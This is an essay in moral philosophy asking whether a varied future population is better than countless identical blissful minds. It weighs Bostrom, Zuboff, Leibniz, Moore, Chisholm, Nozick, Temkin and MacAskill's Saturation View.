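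He also questions how much the fear of losing oneself should count. Few people complain that an orgasm lasts too long because they lose their sense of identity during it. He asks whether anyone should want a far more intense pleasure to stop if it could last for ever. But an orgasm is a short episode in a life that continues afterwards, and someone can welcome losing their sense of self for a while without wanting to lose it permanently.

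Gradients provide variety within a life but not necessarily across lives, so a planner could still make a trillion copies of one mind with ideal ups and downs. Whether those copies would contain a trillion times as much pleasure as a single copy is a separate question.

### Two brains in the same state

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains that are identical down to the last atom and go through the same processes give rise to two experiences or one. The question is how many experiences there are, not how many people. *Duplication* is the view that there are two experiences, which feel exactly alike, and *Unification* is the view that there is one, with two brains underlying it. Bostrom defends Duplication with four arguments.

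The first is moral. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so there is no hedonistic objection to making it. A torturer would also cause no pain if an exact copy of the victim's brain state already existed elsewhere. Bostrom finds this very hard to believe.

The second argument relies on cosmology. The universe is quite likely infinite, and random processes have some chance of producing a brain in any given state. So in an infinite universe, every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere, whatever we do. If Unification is true, nobody can cause a pain or a pleasure, because every possible one already exists.

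Unification would also undermine ordinary scientific evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, a few observers get a reading of 3.1 because their instruments fail. We trust our own reading because, if the true temperature is 2.7, nearly all experiences of measuring it are of seeing 2.7. On Unification there is just one experience of each exact kind, so the correct readings no longer outnumber the mistaken ones.

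Finally, Bostrom argues that Unification is counterintuitive. If it were true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it entered a state that a brain in a distant galaxy had already been in.

Although a conclusion about what is right can't change how many experiences exist, Bostrom uses the moral argument because he thinks the question of how many there are gets part of its meaning from what follows from each answer, and would otherwise be close to a choice of words. A defender of Unification could respond that one pain in two brains is twice as bad as the same pain in one. That would avoid the conclusion about torture, but the same reasoning would make a pleasure in two brains twice as good, so copies of hedonium would count after all.

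### Zuboff's case for one experience

The only explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom found was Zuboff's. In Zuboff's thought experiment, your brain lies at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate lies at the other, and both receive the same signals. A scientist instantly exchanges a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate. It would be strange to say that you have moved to the other end of the table. The scientist then exchanges the other three quarters one at a time, and each time you seem to stay where you are. But the result is the same as if the scientist had picked up the two brains and swapped them, in which case we would say that you had moved.

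Zuboff doesn't believe the difference in history could decide where you are. He concludes that you were at both ends all along, having one experience in two places. He compares an experience to a novel. A shop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* has only one novel and one character of that name. Cutting the copies in half and exchanging the halves changes neither the novel nor the character.

Bostrom replies that the thought experiment does not undermine Duplication. At every stage there are two working brains, each with its own stream of experience. We may be unsure whether to say that the brains changed places or that they stayed put and exchanged their matter, but there are two streams either way. This seems right. The puzzle is about which stream is yours, and concluding from it that there is only one stream requires assuming that this question must have an answer.

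Zuboff also argues from probability. If you could have existed only from one particular sperm cell out of 200 million, and the same was true of your parents and earlier ancestors, you are extremely lucky to exist. Your existence is unsurprising if any conscious being would have been you. Closer to Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* raises the objection that only those who came to exist can wonder about their luck. Zuboff answers that, on the ordinary view, it was still far more likely that someone else would be the lucky one. Even if this argument succeeds, it is about who you are and doesn't settle Bostrom's question of how many experiences there are.

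Zuboff ends up with a much more radical view, *universalism*, on which all conscious beings are the same person. Ethically, this implies, among other things, that self-interest should extend to everyone. Universalism alone would not reduce the value of hedonium, since one person can have many pleasures. The threat to hedonium comes from the earlier claim that exactly similar experiences are a single experience.

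### What copying is worth

If Duplication is true, a trillion identical blissful minds have a trillion times the pleasure of one, and the case for hedonium on the total view stands. The total then depends on what makes two minds separate. Bostrom imagines a computer running a conscious program and splits each of its wires lengthwise with a thin insulating sheet. This turns one computer into two, because each half would carry on independently if the other received different inputs. If the designer instead doubles each small component but rejoins the outputs before the next component, there is still only one stream of experience.

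A planner can't multiply minds just by adding redundant parts. This also limits one of the shortcuts in *Superintelligence*, letting many minds share most of their machinery, because identical minds that share all of it are only one mind.

Unreliable hardware raises a further difficulty. Suppose a computer's components are partly random, but on one run they all happen to do what reliable ones would have done. Bostrom argues that such a run may produce a fraction of an experience, say 0.85 of one. The experience would feel no different to the subject, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have the same headache. If unreliable components used half the energy of reliable ones and produced 0.85 of a mind, the planner would get 1.7 minds from the energy otherwise needed for one. The most efficient hedonium might therefore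 consist of a vast number of fractional minds.

On Unification, by contrast, an exact copy adds nothing. Instances of pure bliss without any content can hardly differ from one another, so filling a galaxy with them might produce no more pleasure than a single instance. But MacAskill points out in the follow-up post on his blog that a tiny change, such as a different shade in the background, turns a copy into a new experience that counts in full. A design with 100 such details, each of which could take two forms, would have about a million trillion trillion versions, so the planner could use a different one each time and lose almost no efficiency. This would not satisfy anyone who objects to a universe of copies, because the experiences would differ only in trivial details.

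MacAskill tried to base the Saturation View on Unification and gave up for this reason. Unification appears in Scott Alexander's story *Answer to Job*, in which God explains that two people completely filled with bliss would be just one person. God can create further worlds without giving anything up, so even a life as hard as Job's is worth adding if it is good overall. A planner with limited resources would never create someone like Job, because another slightly altered blissful life would always be a better use of them.

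To avoid this result, near-copies must lose value as well. Heyman proposes measuring the information in happy experiences, for example by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Two similar descriptions need less information together than separately. If you already have the text of *Hamlet*, you can describe a version in which the prince is called Bob by giving one instruction about replacing names. On one version of Heyman's theory, the value of two happy experiences is

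V = (I₁ + I₂) / (K₁ + K₂) × K₁₂

where each I is the intensity of an experience, each K is the information in it, and K₁₂ is the information needed to describe both together. Suppose that each experience has intensity 10 and contains 100 bits of information, and that describing a change of background colour takes 5 bits. The three views then value a pair as follows, if we add up pleasure in the first two columns:

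| The two experiences | Duplication | Unification | Heyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly alike | 20 | 10 | About 10 |
| Different only in background colour | 20 | 20 | About 10.5 |
| Nothing in common | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Heyman's theory gives a more believable value to the change of colour, but its foundation is open to question. Heyman argues that if functionalism is true, experiences are fundamentally information, so the natural way to add them up is to measure their joint information. A functionalist can instead say that an experience is the running of a process, and that running the same process twice produces two experiences. And if the same discount applied to suffering, the second of two identical tortures would make things almost no worse, the result that made Unification so hard to accept.

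Kolmogorov complexity also rewards the wrong differences. Random patterns have no short description, so a planner could score very well by giving each blissful copy its own screen of random static to enjoy. Heyman suggests the measure only as an approximation to the right one. A better measure would give little weight to static and wallpaper and a great deal to the difference between, say, composing a symphony and climbing a mountain. It would be hard to design one without some view about which differences are worth having.

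## Variety and organic unity in the history of value theory

Long before anyone imagined hedonium, philosophers were asking which differences are worth having. They came to the question by wondering why God, a perfect being who could make anything, would create stones and worms as well as angels. One might expect such a creator to make only the best kind of creature, and a great many of them.

In *The Great Chain of Being* (1936), the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy traces the classic answer to Plato's *Timaeus*. Plato reasons that a good creator is free of envy and so begrudges existence to nothing that could have it. The world must therefore contain every possible kind of living thing. Lovejoy calls this the *principle of plenitude*, a name he also uses for related claims, including that a world is better the more things it contains. Plato's version requires only that every kind have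 a member, so it gives the creator no reason to make a second copy of anything.

Thomas Aquinas gives a different argument in *The Diversity among Things in General*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*. God created things to share and represent his own goodness. No single creature can represent it adequately, so God made many kinds, each of which supplies something the others lack. Aquinas thinks a species has many members only so that it can survive their deaths, and that one member is enough if it can't perish.

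Aquinas also denies that anyone could aim at number for its own sake. If two worlds were better than one just because there were more of them, three would be better than two, and so on without end, and he thinks something endless can't be a goal. A defender of the total view can reject this argument, because a planner with 100 units of resources has a definite best plan even though 200 units would allow a better one.

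Lovejoy quotes a passage from Aquinas that is very close to MacAskill's comparison of Variety and Homogeneity. Aquinas rejects the argument that because an angel is better than a stone, two angels must be better than an angel and a stone. He replies that two natures are better than one, and that a universe containing angels and other things is better than one containing only angels. Elsewhere he compares the universe to an animal, which would be ruined if all its parts were as noble as its eyes. This comparison supports variety only as a means, because an animal needs feet for what they do for the rest of the animal, and it's hard to see what a stone does for an angel. To show that the stone makes the universe better in itself, Aquinas has to rely on the premise that creation exists to represent God's goodness, and a secular planner doesn't have that aim.

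Another problem with plenitude is that, taken literally, it would require miserable kinds of lives as well as happy ones. In the eighteenth century, Archbishop William King used it to explain why God made predators. A world without them would have been more peaceful, but it would have contained less life and fewer kinds of it. Lovejoy observes that King's God loved abundance and variety more than he wanted to spare his creatures pain. More generally, he objects that under plenitude, how desirable it is for a thing to exist doesn't depend on how excellent the thing is. Someone today who wants a varied future can avoid requiring miserable lives by asking only for variety among good ones, but then they need a standard of goodness that doesn't come from variety.

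### A thousand copies of Virgil

Leibniz, in *Theodicy* (1710), argued for variety with more worldly examples. He wrote that Midas was less rich when he had only gold, and that it would be unreasonable to fill a library with a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil, to break all one's china and drink only from gold cups, or to eat nothing but partridge. He thought that multiplying one thing alone, however noble, is superfluous and even a kind of poverty. After Forethought published his draft on the Saturation View, MacAskill counted Leibniz among the view's forerunners, along with Plato, Plotinus, Aquinas and Lovejoy.

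Lovejoy was not persuaded by Leibniz's library example. He pointed out that many critics of Leibniz's time would not have found it evident that two copies of Virgil are worth less than one copy plus a copy of the worst epic ever written. The examples are also a poor guide to populations because each involves an owner, who gains little from a second copy of a poem he already has. A second happy person enjoys her life as much as the first does, whether or not anyone else has already lived one like it.

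Leibniz believed that no two things are exactly alike, because things that shared every property would be a single thing. As Lloyd Strickland explains in *Leibniz Reinterpreted* (2006), this means that God gets a variety of individuals just by making many of them. Even a thousand copies of Virgil would all differ in some scratch or fold, so Leibniz's complaint about the library must be that it lacks different *kinds* of book.

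That requires some way of sorting things into kinds, and Leibniz struggled to find one. If the slightest difference put two things in different species, every individual would be its own species, a conclusion he rejected. Sorting creatures by appearance or ancestry gave only provisional results. Leibniz concluded that the members of a species share an unchanging inner nature, but that we don't know enough about the inner nature of things to judge it accurately. Heyman's information measure had much the same difficulty with random static. Leibniz saw that trivial differences shouldn't count, but a planner can't use an inner nature nobody can identify to decide which differences are trivial.

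In *The Ultimate Origin of Things*, Leibniz describes the creator's problem as fitting as many kinds as possible into a world of limited capacity. This resembles the planner's problem with 100 units of resource, except that the aim is to maximise the number of kinds. A planner who cared about nothing else would make one life each of types A, B and C, and then look for a fourth type, even if its welfare was close to zero.

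Leibniz did not go quite that far. He was certain that God cares more about a man than about a lion, but not that God would prefer one man to the entire species of lions. This suggests that individual excellence has some value and the survival of a kind has much more. He also thought the best world combines the richest phenomena with the simplest laws, so a jumble of unrelated kinds would not have satisfied him.

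### Moore's principle

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore argues that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Moore called such a whole *organic*, and later philosophers call it an *organic unity*. This general principle would make it possible to improve the universe by replacing an angel with a stone, even if an angel is better than a stone.

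His main example is consciousness of a beautiful object. A beautiful thing that nobody is aware of has little or no value. Consciousness doesn't seem to be worth much by itself either, since people often have experiences that are worthless or even bad. But being conscious of something beautiful is very good. If the unseen object and bare consciousness each had a value of 1, the two together might be worth 100, and most of that value would belong to neither part.

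Moore insisted that the parts are worth no more inside the whole than outside it. A pair of stones is two in number, but it doesn't follow that each stone is two. In the same way, a valuable whole can have parts that are worth nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* explains why Moore needed this claim. He thought a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own nature, so a pleasure must be equally good wherever it occurs. Yet taking pleasure in someone's suffering seems bad. Moore could say the pleasure is still good but belongs to a whole bad enough to outweigh it.

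Moore's principle of organic unities allows anyone who values variety to hold that a varied population is worth more than the sum of the lives in it. But someone who values uniformity could equally claim that a trillion identical, joyful minds form an organic unity, and that a single different mind would spoil it. The principle therefore answers the objection that value has to be additive, but it gives no reason to think that variety makes a whole better.

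It is also unclear whether a population is a whole in the relevant sense. A viewer is connected to a painting by looking at it, but two people in galaxies that never exchange a signal have no such connection. Aquinas thought all created things belong to one world because God ordered them to one another and to a single end. Anyone who doesn't share that belief needs another reason to evaluate everything that ever lives as a single object.

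### Variety and improvement within a life

*Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) traces earlier discussions of the idea to the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano, whose views Roderick Chisholm later explained and developed. They held that two features of a sequence of goods can make it better than the sum of those goods. One is improvement, or *bonum progressionis*. A life whose four stages have values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 is better than one that goes 8, 6, 4, 2, although both add up to 20. The other is variety, or *bonum variationis*. If two lives have the same number of equally good days, the one with suitably different days is better than the one that repeats a single day.

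Chisholm's best example of variety involves two exactly similar paintings and a piece of music. Suppose that contemplating either painting is worth 10 and listening to the music is worth 9. Contemplating both paintings then adds up to 20, and one painting and the music add up to 19, but Chisholm thinks the second combination is better. If he is right, replacing something good with something slightly better can make the whole worse. By contrast, replacing one plank in a row with a longer plank always makes the row longer, and we can measure a quantity by adding up its parts only if it works this way. The example therefore challenges the idea of summing value, and unlike Moore's examples of beauty and malice, it does so using variety.

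Some philosophers deny that organic unities exist. Michael Zimmerman casts doubt on Moore's principle in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* (2015). Heathwood describes Zimmerman's earlier proposal about malicious pleasure, which is that perhaps only being pleased *about something* has value, because simply being pleased is not a specific enough state. Malicious pleasure would then have no good part for the whole to outweigh. This won't help with Chisholm's paintings, because contemplating a particular painting is already a specific state. Someone who wants to add up the values of the parts could say instead that the second painting bores us, so contemplating it is not worth 10.

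The two claims also have different consequences for copying. A trillion identical lives can all get steadily better, so the value of improvement within a life gives a planner no reason to avoid copies. If the planner applied the same idea to the whole of history, it could even be a reason to make early lives worse, because a civilisation that makes the best possible lives from the start has no room to improve. Chisholm's claim about variety bears directly on copying only if it holds between lives as well as within them. His example concerns what one person might contemplate, and someone could accept it while thinking that a copy on another planet does not make the original less valuable.

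### What a second identical life adds

Suppose we extend the claim to populations. Two people each have a life at welfare level 10, and we judge the pair to be worth 20 if their lives are different but only 16 if they are exactly alike. We then have to explain why the identical pair is worth 4 less, even though each life is still at level 10.

Thomas Hurka distinguishes two ways of reading claims like this. On the *holistic* reading, which was Moore's, the parts keep their values and the whole has some further value of its own, which may be negative. On the *conditional* reading, which Christine Korsgaard has defended, the parts themselves change value when they enter the whole, so the whole needs no further value. In the case of the two identical lives, the readings give these sums:

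| Reading | First life | Second life | The pair as a whole | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 10 | 10 | −4 | 16 |
| Conditional, with the loss falling on the second life | 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Conditional, with the loss shared | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |

The two readings give the same total here, and Hurka shows that they can always be made to agree about overall value. A planner can therefore tell which future is better without choosing between them. The readings differ in what they imply about the individual lives.

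On the conditional reading, we have to decide which life loses value. If one person lived first, we might say that the later life counts for less. If both live at the same time, nothing distinguishes them, so choosing one would be arbitrary. We could instead divide the loss between them, but then your life would contribute less value to the world if someone began an identical one in another galaxy. You would be as well off as before, at level 10, but it is still odd to locate the problem in your life when there is nothing wrong with it. For variety, the holistic reading seems more natural, since the missing range of lives would be a feature of the pair.

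Philosophers have also argued about which reading is correct in general. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, prefers to let the value of the parts vary, and bases this on a link between values and reasons. Campbell Brown defends Moore in *Two kinds of holism about values* (2007). If the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, and a part has the same value everywhere, then *atomism* follows. Brown calls atomism absurd, so one of the two assumptions must be rejected. Like Moore, he rejects the first. He argues that letting the value of parts vary multiplies values needlessly, and that keeping it fixed better preserves the link with reasons on which Dancy relies. The table illustrates the first complaint, since the same life is worth 10, 8 or 6 depending on the lives around it.

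Atomism is much less obviously absurd when the parts are whole lives. Atomism about lives is just the total view. Someone can agree that beauty needs an observer and that malicious pleasure is bad, and still think the value of a population is the sum of the welfare in it.

### Nozick on unity and diversity

Moore left open what makes some wholes better than others. Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that intrinsic value basically consists in degree of organic unity, a phrase he used more narrowly than Moore. For Nozick, a thing has organic unity when it unifies diverse material, as a good painting does with its colours, shapes and themes. Its degree of organic unity rises with the diversity of the material and with how tightly the thing unifies it.

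Nozick gave no formula, but a crude one is enough to see how the proposal works. Suppose we score diversity and unity from 0 to 1 and multiply them:

| | Diversity | Unity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit of hedonium | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Random noise | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A civilisation with a long history | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |

Hedonium does badly on organic unity because bliss without memory, perception or thought contains almost nothing to unify. Random noise also does badly, because nothing holds its many differences together. That result gives organic unity an advantage over Kolmogorov complexity, which is highest for random noise. Organic unity also fits Leibniz's idea that the best world has rich phenomena and simple laws.

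Copies are harder to deal with. Suppose that the civilisation in the table is the best design available, and that the planner has enough resources for a million of them. If we score each civilisation separately and add up the results, a million copies are worth 420,000, and the planner should make nothing else. The best future would then be complex but uniform. If we score the universe as a whole, the copies add hardly any diversity, but a million different civilisations that never met would have little unity. To score well, the planner would have to connect them, perhaps through trade or shared institutions, and the distances between galaxies might make that impossible. Nozick's proposal therefore favours a varied future only if we apply it to the whole universe, and it then requires unity as well as variety.

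There are also reasons to doubt that value consists in organic unity. A simple creature in agony has little going on in its mind, yet its pain matters a great deal. A tyranny that brings millions of different people under a single plan doesn't seem better for doing so more thoroughly. Organic unity is more plausible as one good among several, with happiness and freedom counted separately.

### Temkin's capped model

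If there are several goods, we need to know whether a huge amount of one can make up for the absence of the rest. It can't on the *capped model* that Larry Temkin discusses in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), because each ideal, such as total welfare or equality, can contribute only so much to how good an outcome is. Temkin compares this to all-round gymnastics under the old scoring system, in which nobody could get more than 10 for any event, so a gymnast who was brilliant on the vault but hopeless at everything else could not win by getting even better at the vault.

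The model would appeal to someone who dislikes hedonium. The additive pluralist had to prefer stripped-down minds, with 12 units of pleasure per unit of resource, to companions with 4 of pleasure, 2 of knowledge and 4 of friendship. But if each good can contribute at most 400 and there are 100 units of resource, only 400 of the 1,200 units of pleasure that the stripped-down minds produce will count. The companions produce 400 of pleasure, 200 of knowledge and 400 of friendship, for a total of 1,000.

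The caps rule out hedonium, but they don't produce a varied future, because all 100 units still go to copies of the same companion. If the planner's budget doubled, the companions alone would reach all three caps, and further resources couldn't make the future better. To get different types of lives, Temkin's planner would have to count variety as a further ideal or put a separate cap on what each type can contribute. If variety were a further ideal, its cap would also limit how much welfare was worth giving up for it.

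### Balance and the Pareto principle

Caps conflict with the seemingly obvious principle that one outcome is better overall than another if it is better in some respect and at least as good in every other respect. Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, call this principle *Strong Pareto* and defend it against the charge that organic unities violate it. It differs from the Pareto principle in the proof about Variety and Homogeneity because it compares outcomes by goods or respects instead of by people.

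Ruth Chang argues that more pleasure can make a life worse by unbalancing it. In Hedden and Muñoz's numerical version of her example, one life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another scores 100 for pleasure and 50 for meaning. If the second life is worse because it's lopsided, an improvement in one respect has made things worse overall.

They give two replies. The first is that if imbalance makes a life worse, then balance is itself a respect in which lives can be better or worse, and it should have its own score. They suggest minus twice the gap between pleasure and meaning. The lives now score (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100). The second life is worse in one respect, so Strong Pareto no longer implies that it is better. The second reply is that balance might matter only because each good has diminishing returns. If we add up the square roots of the scores, a life with 49 of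 each good gets 14, while a life with 100 of one and none of the other gets 10. But extra pleasure always raises the total, so Strong Pareto still holds.

Someone who values variety can use either reply, giving variety its own score or applying a flattening curve to each type of life, as the planner did with square roots in the earlier example. The curve has to keep rising, however slowly. Under a cap like the one on pleasure, the 401st unit adds nothing, so Strong Pareto fails if that unit makes the outcome better in respect of pleasure. The curve can still approach a limit, as long as it never reaches it.

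Neither reply removes the earlier conflict with the Pareto principle about people. We can say that the world of the painter, the mathematician and the diver is better in respect of variety, but not that this benefits any of the three. The closest parallel is the *levelling-down objection* to equality, which Hedden and Muñoz mention in connection with balance. Reducing the pleasure in a lopsided life would improve its balance, and some people find it absurd that this could make the life better in any way. They could say the same about making the painter worse off for the sake of variety.

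It's also very easy to add a score for variety, or one for uniformity, and Strong Pareto would hold in either case. The principle doesn't determine how much the new score should count. If we add up the three scores in the example about balance, where the penalty is twice the gap, the balanced life wins by 100 to 50. But that penalty was only an illustration. With a penalty of half the gap, the lopsided life would win by 125 to 100, and with a penalty equal to the gap, the two would tie. A planner who wants to trade welfare for variety needs a similar number, and can get it only from judgements about particular lives and worlds.

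## Whether the preference for variety can be explained away

Forethought bases part of its case for variety on a judgement about a single moment. The moment might be falling in love or having a flash of creative insight, and it is so wonderful that you would give up years of ordinary happiness to experience it. Some other moment would be very slightly better and take the same resources, so the planner produces that one almost endlessly and the first never happens. MacAskill thinks this would be a tremendous loss.

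Suppose a planner can produce a trillion identical moments, each worth 100 units of welfare, or replace one of them with a different moment that the world would otherwise lack, worth 99.9. The swap would lower total welfare by a tenth of a unit out of 100 trillion. Anyone who thinks it would still improve the world gives variety some value of its own, though it might be very little.

The example may be persuasive partly because we can picture only one of its two moments. We imagine someone falling in love but learn nothing about the moment that replaces it. If we swap the descriptions, so that the universe is full of people falling in love and lacks only a slightly inferior moment that we can't picture, the omission seems less tragic.

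Some of MacAskill's readers applied the same idea to bad experiences. If it matters that every wonderful kind of moment happens at least once, it might also seem worse for people to suffer many kinds of torture than to suffer equally from one kind. The readers found this implausible. MacAskill writes in his follow-up post that his intuitions are mixed, but that he weakly feels the varied tortures are worse. Someone who doesn't feel this can still hold that variety matters only among good things, but they should ask whether they were responding to the missing *kind* of moment or just to how attractive it sounded.

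### From one varied life to many lives

MacAskill begins his next argument by asking you to imagine living for an extraordinarily long time. You can either have a wide range of wonderful experiences or repeat the single best one again and again, and you would never get bored. He expects most of us would still choose the varied life.

Even a hedonist can prefer variety. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that a pleasure adds nothing in itself to a person's well-being unless it brings something qualitatively new. He uses this to explain what is wrong with the life of Fred Feldman's character Porky, who spends many happy years having sex with pigs. Porky's pleasures soon become more of the same, so living longer hardly improves his life. One objection is that a cup of coffee every morning is surely worth something. Bramble replies that many of these pleasures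 are subtly new, because the company or the conversation is different, and that the rest help us by relaxing or reviving us. It still seems harsh to say that the hundredth scent of a favourite flower is worth nothing in itself.

But Bramble's view wouldn't stop a planner from making copies. Suppose one mind has the same blissful experience a million times. On his view, only the first adds anything in itself to that mind's well-being. If a million identical minds have the experience once each, each gets the full benefit because the experience is new to it. The planner should therefore avoid repetition within a life but can copy that life as often as resources allow.

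MacAskill extends the argument from one life to many by using the *impartial observer*, a test he credits to C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare. You decide which of two worlds is better by asking which you would choose if you had to live through every life in the world you chose. Utilitarians have used this test to argue for ignoring the boundaries between people. MacAskill adds that if you would want variety in the experiences of one life, you should also want it across all the lives you would have to live.

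Whether you would choose Variety if you had to live these lives one after another depends on whether you would remember them. If you did, your second life as the diver would no longer be a copy of the first, because you would know what was coming. If you forgot each life before the next began, every dive would feel like your first, and choosing Variety would mean caring about repetition you would never notice. Some people do seem to care about this. They wouldn't want to relive today forever, even if they forgot it every night. But the argument needs this preference, which is less common than wanting new experiences.

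The test also transfers other preferences from one life to many. We accept a painful operation because the person who suffers also gets better. If we apply the same reasoning across lives, one person's greater joy can justify another's agony. Critics of utilitarianism reject that, and they have just as much reason to reject the step from preferring a varied life to preferring a varied world. The argument is therefore addressed mainly to utilitarians.

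Utilitarians can respond in two ways, which MacAskill describes using the philosopher John Broome's terms. A *uniting* approach treats all beings like parts of one person, so what has happened in other lives can affect the value of what happens in yours. On a *disuniting* approach, the value of each moment is independent of every other, even within a single life. Both deny that the boundaries between people have special importance. Disuniting leads most naturally to the total view, and it implies that your preference for a varied life was a mistake. The argument therefore gives utilitarians a reason to want varied worlds only if they trust the preference about a single life more than they trust adding up the value of separate moments. Zuboff's universalism, which holds that all conscious beings are literally one person, would support uniting, but MacAskill doesn't want to rely heavily on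 metaphysics and claims only that the argument has some weight.

### Originals and replicas

A third argument is that doing or making something for the first time has special value. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica of it, and each further replica seems to add less. Reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement the first time than the thousandth. Forethought suggests that the same may be true of lives and experiences.

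These examples mix being first with other things. The first people to reach the Pole faced dangers that later visitors can largely avoid, and someone who casts a replica of *David* doesn't have to design it. To isolate being first, suppose a sculptor on a distant planet who has never heard of Michelangelo spends years carving a statue that happens to be exactly like *David*. This hardly seems a lesser achievement. If it isn't, then we value the original statue largely for the work that went into it, and an exact copy of a person's life would contain just as much work as the original life.

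Like Leibniz's copies of Virgil, a statue is also good mainly for its audience, which makes it a poor guide to the value of lives. Forethought's second version of the argument addresses this by placing the value in the new type of experience that *David* made possible and the replicas did not. This explains why someone who cares only about welfare might prize the original, but only if they already think that a new type of experience adds more to the world than another instance of an old one. The argument therefore helps defenders of variety explain the value of art, but it gives other people little reason to adopt their view.

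### Boredom and double counting

The simplest explanation for all these reactions is that we imagine being bored by the repetition. Nobody in Homogeneity could be bored by it, because nobody relives anything. Only the reader surveys a trillion identical lives, and reading about them is tedious.

Defenders of variety reply that the examples rule out boredom, but readers may not manage to ignore it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reviews experiments on Nozick's thought experiment, in which people often disregard what they are told. In one, 34 per cent of those who refused to enter the machine gave reasons that the scenario excluded, such as that it might break down. Philosophers aren't noticeably better at this. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found such failures of imagination among 46 per cent of the philosophers who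 preferred reality and 39 per cent of the non-philosophers who did.

Bramble accepts that variety keeps experiences pleasant, but suspects that we lose interest in things partly because we sense that they have few new pleasures left to offer. Boredom would then be a response to the value of variety rather than a way to explain that value away. Bramble admits that this is pure speculation. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly counts boredom among the important human values. But boredom would be useful even if variety had no value in itself, because it makes us stop doing things that are no longer worth the effort.

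A related explanation is that we count variety twice. As Lammens pointed out, the welfare levels in the example already reflect any harm from uniformity, so marking Homogeneity down for uniformity would penalise it twice. MacAskill answers that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about variety benefiting anyone in particular.

We can test whether someone is counting twice by using an example in which the extra variety couldn't affect anyone's welfare. Suppose two galaxies will never exchange a signal, and each is full of different people with different histories. The second galaxy can either duplicate the first exactly or have its own history with the same amount of welfare. Everyone's surroundings are equally varied in both cases. Someone who still prefers two different histories isn't just concerned about the inhabitants' welfare. This preference may well be weaker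 than their preference for Variety over Homogeneity, and the difference would roughly measure how much double counting contributed.

### Variety as a way of discovering what is good

People may also value variety because it has been useful. Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian educational reformer, argued that people need a variety of situations as well as freedom to develop their abilities, and that even the freest person is "thwarted and hindered in his development by uniformity of position". John Stuart Mill used a passage from Humboldt as the epigraph to *On Liberty*, where he argued for "experiments in living". People differ in what suits them, and nobody can work out the best way of life by reasoning alone, so a society has to let people try different ones and learn from the results.

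Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* (2026) applies these ideas to the Saturation View. It agrees that a varied future is better than one of copies but denies that variety is an end in itself. Knowledge of what is worth doing is scattered among families, traders, artisans and communities, and much of it exists only in practice, so no planner can collect it. Karl Popper argued that we can't anticipate today what we will only know tomorrow. On this view, a theorist who ranks whole futures assumes answers to questions that future people haven't yet worked out.

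This is a strong objection to anyone who wants to start building hedonium now. It doesn't explain the preference for Variety so easily, because in MacAskill's example we know how good every life is and there is nothing left to discover. Cosmos Institute could reply that we will never know that much. But we can still ask which world would be better if we did, just as we can ask whether a painless lie is wrong without believing that many lies are painless.

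The two positions have different implications if free people all come to want the same way of life. Suppose this happens after thousands of years of experiments and argument, and each person is right that this life is the best available to them. Someone who values variety only for the sake of discovery and free development should have no objection. MacAskill, however, thinks the convergence could be a huge loss. He suggests that people might all prefer an agreement under which different groups live very differently, since each person would gain little by being different alone. Readers who are content with the convergence probably value variety only as a means.

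The feeling that variety is valuable in itself is not evidence against this explanation. Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, points out that even if pleasure is the only good, people may produce more of it by treating other things as ends. For example, someone who kept calculating how much pleasure a friend brought would probably get less from the friendship. Likewise, a society that loved variety for its own sake might make more discoveries than one that gave up on each experiment as soon as it looked unpromising. MacAskill accepts that variety is often useful and reports that Homogeneity still seems worse to him after allowing for this, but we can't tell from his report whether he has allowed for it enough.

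### Hedging without noticing

We might also prefer Variety because we aren't sure what is good. A world with many kinds of lives is more likely to contain at least some of whatever turns out to matter. If this is our reason, we are being cautious, and our preference isn't evidence about whether variety has value in itself.

Uncertainty about whether variety has value could explain the preference for it, and this explanation is hard to rule out when variety requires giving up little welfare. Suppose the varied world has a millionth less total welfare, and someone is 99 per cent sure that variety is worthless but gives a 1 per cent chance to the view that it would make the world 1 per cent better. If the two views measure value on the same scale, the expected gain from variety is 0.01 per cent, a hundred times the loss in welfare. She should therefore choose the varied world despite being almost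 certain that it is worse.

So examples with tiny differences in welfare, like the one about the missing moment, are poor evidence about what people believe. A willingness to make large sacrifices would be better evidence. If someone would give up a tenth of all welfare for variety, a 1 per cent doubt doesn't explain it. We can also ask people which world is *better*, rather than which they would choose, since someone who is hedging can think Homogeneity is better and still choose Variety. MacAskill's own judgement is about which world is better, and he makes it while agreeing that we should sometimes hedge deliberately.

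Some of his readers, however, simply think that Homogeneity is the best possible future, and he concedes that the Saturation View probably won't do much to persuade them.

### The case for hedonium

In a universe of hedonium, every experience is as good for its subject as it can be, given the resources it uses. A varied future must contain some experiences that are less good than their subjects could have had. MacAskill compares objecting to this to a complaint from one part of a person's life that it didn't get the best moment instead. He thinks this complaint misunderstands the value of the life as a whole. But within a life, the person who has the lesser moment also has the richer life. If the planner gives the painter a slightly worse life than the diver's for the sake of variety, the painter gets nothing in return.

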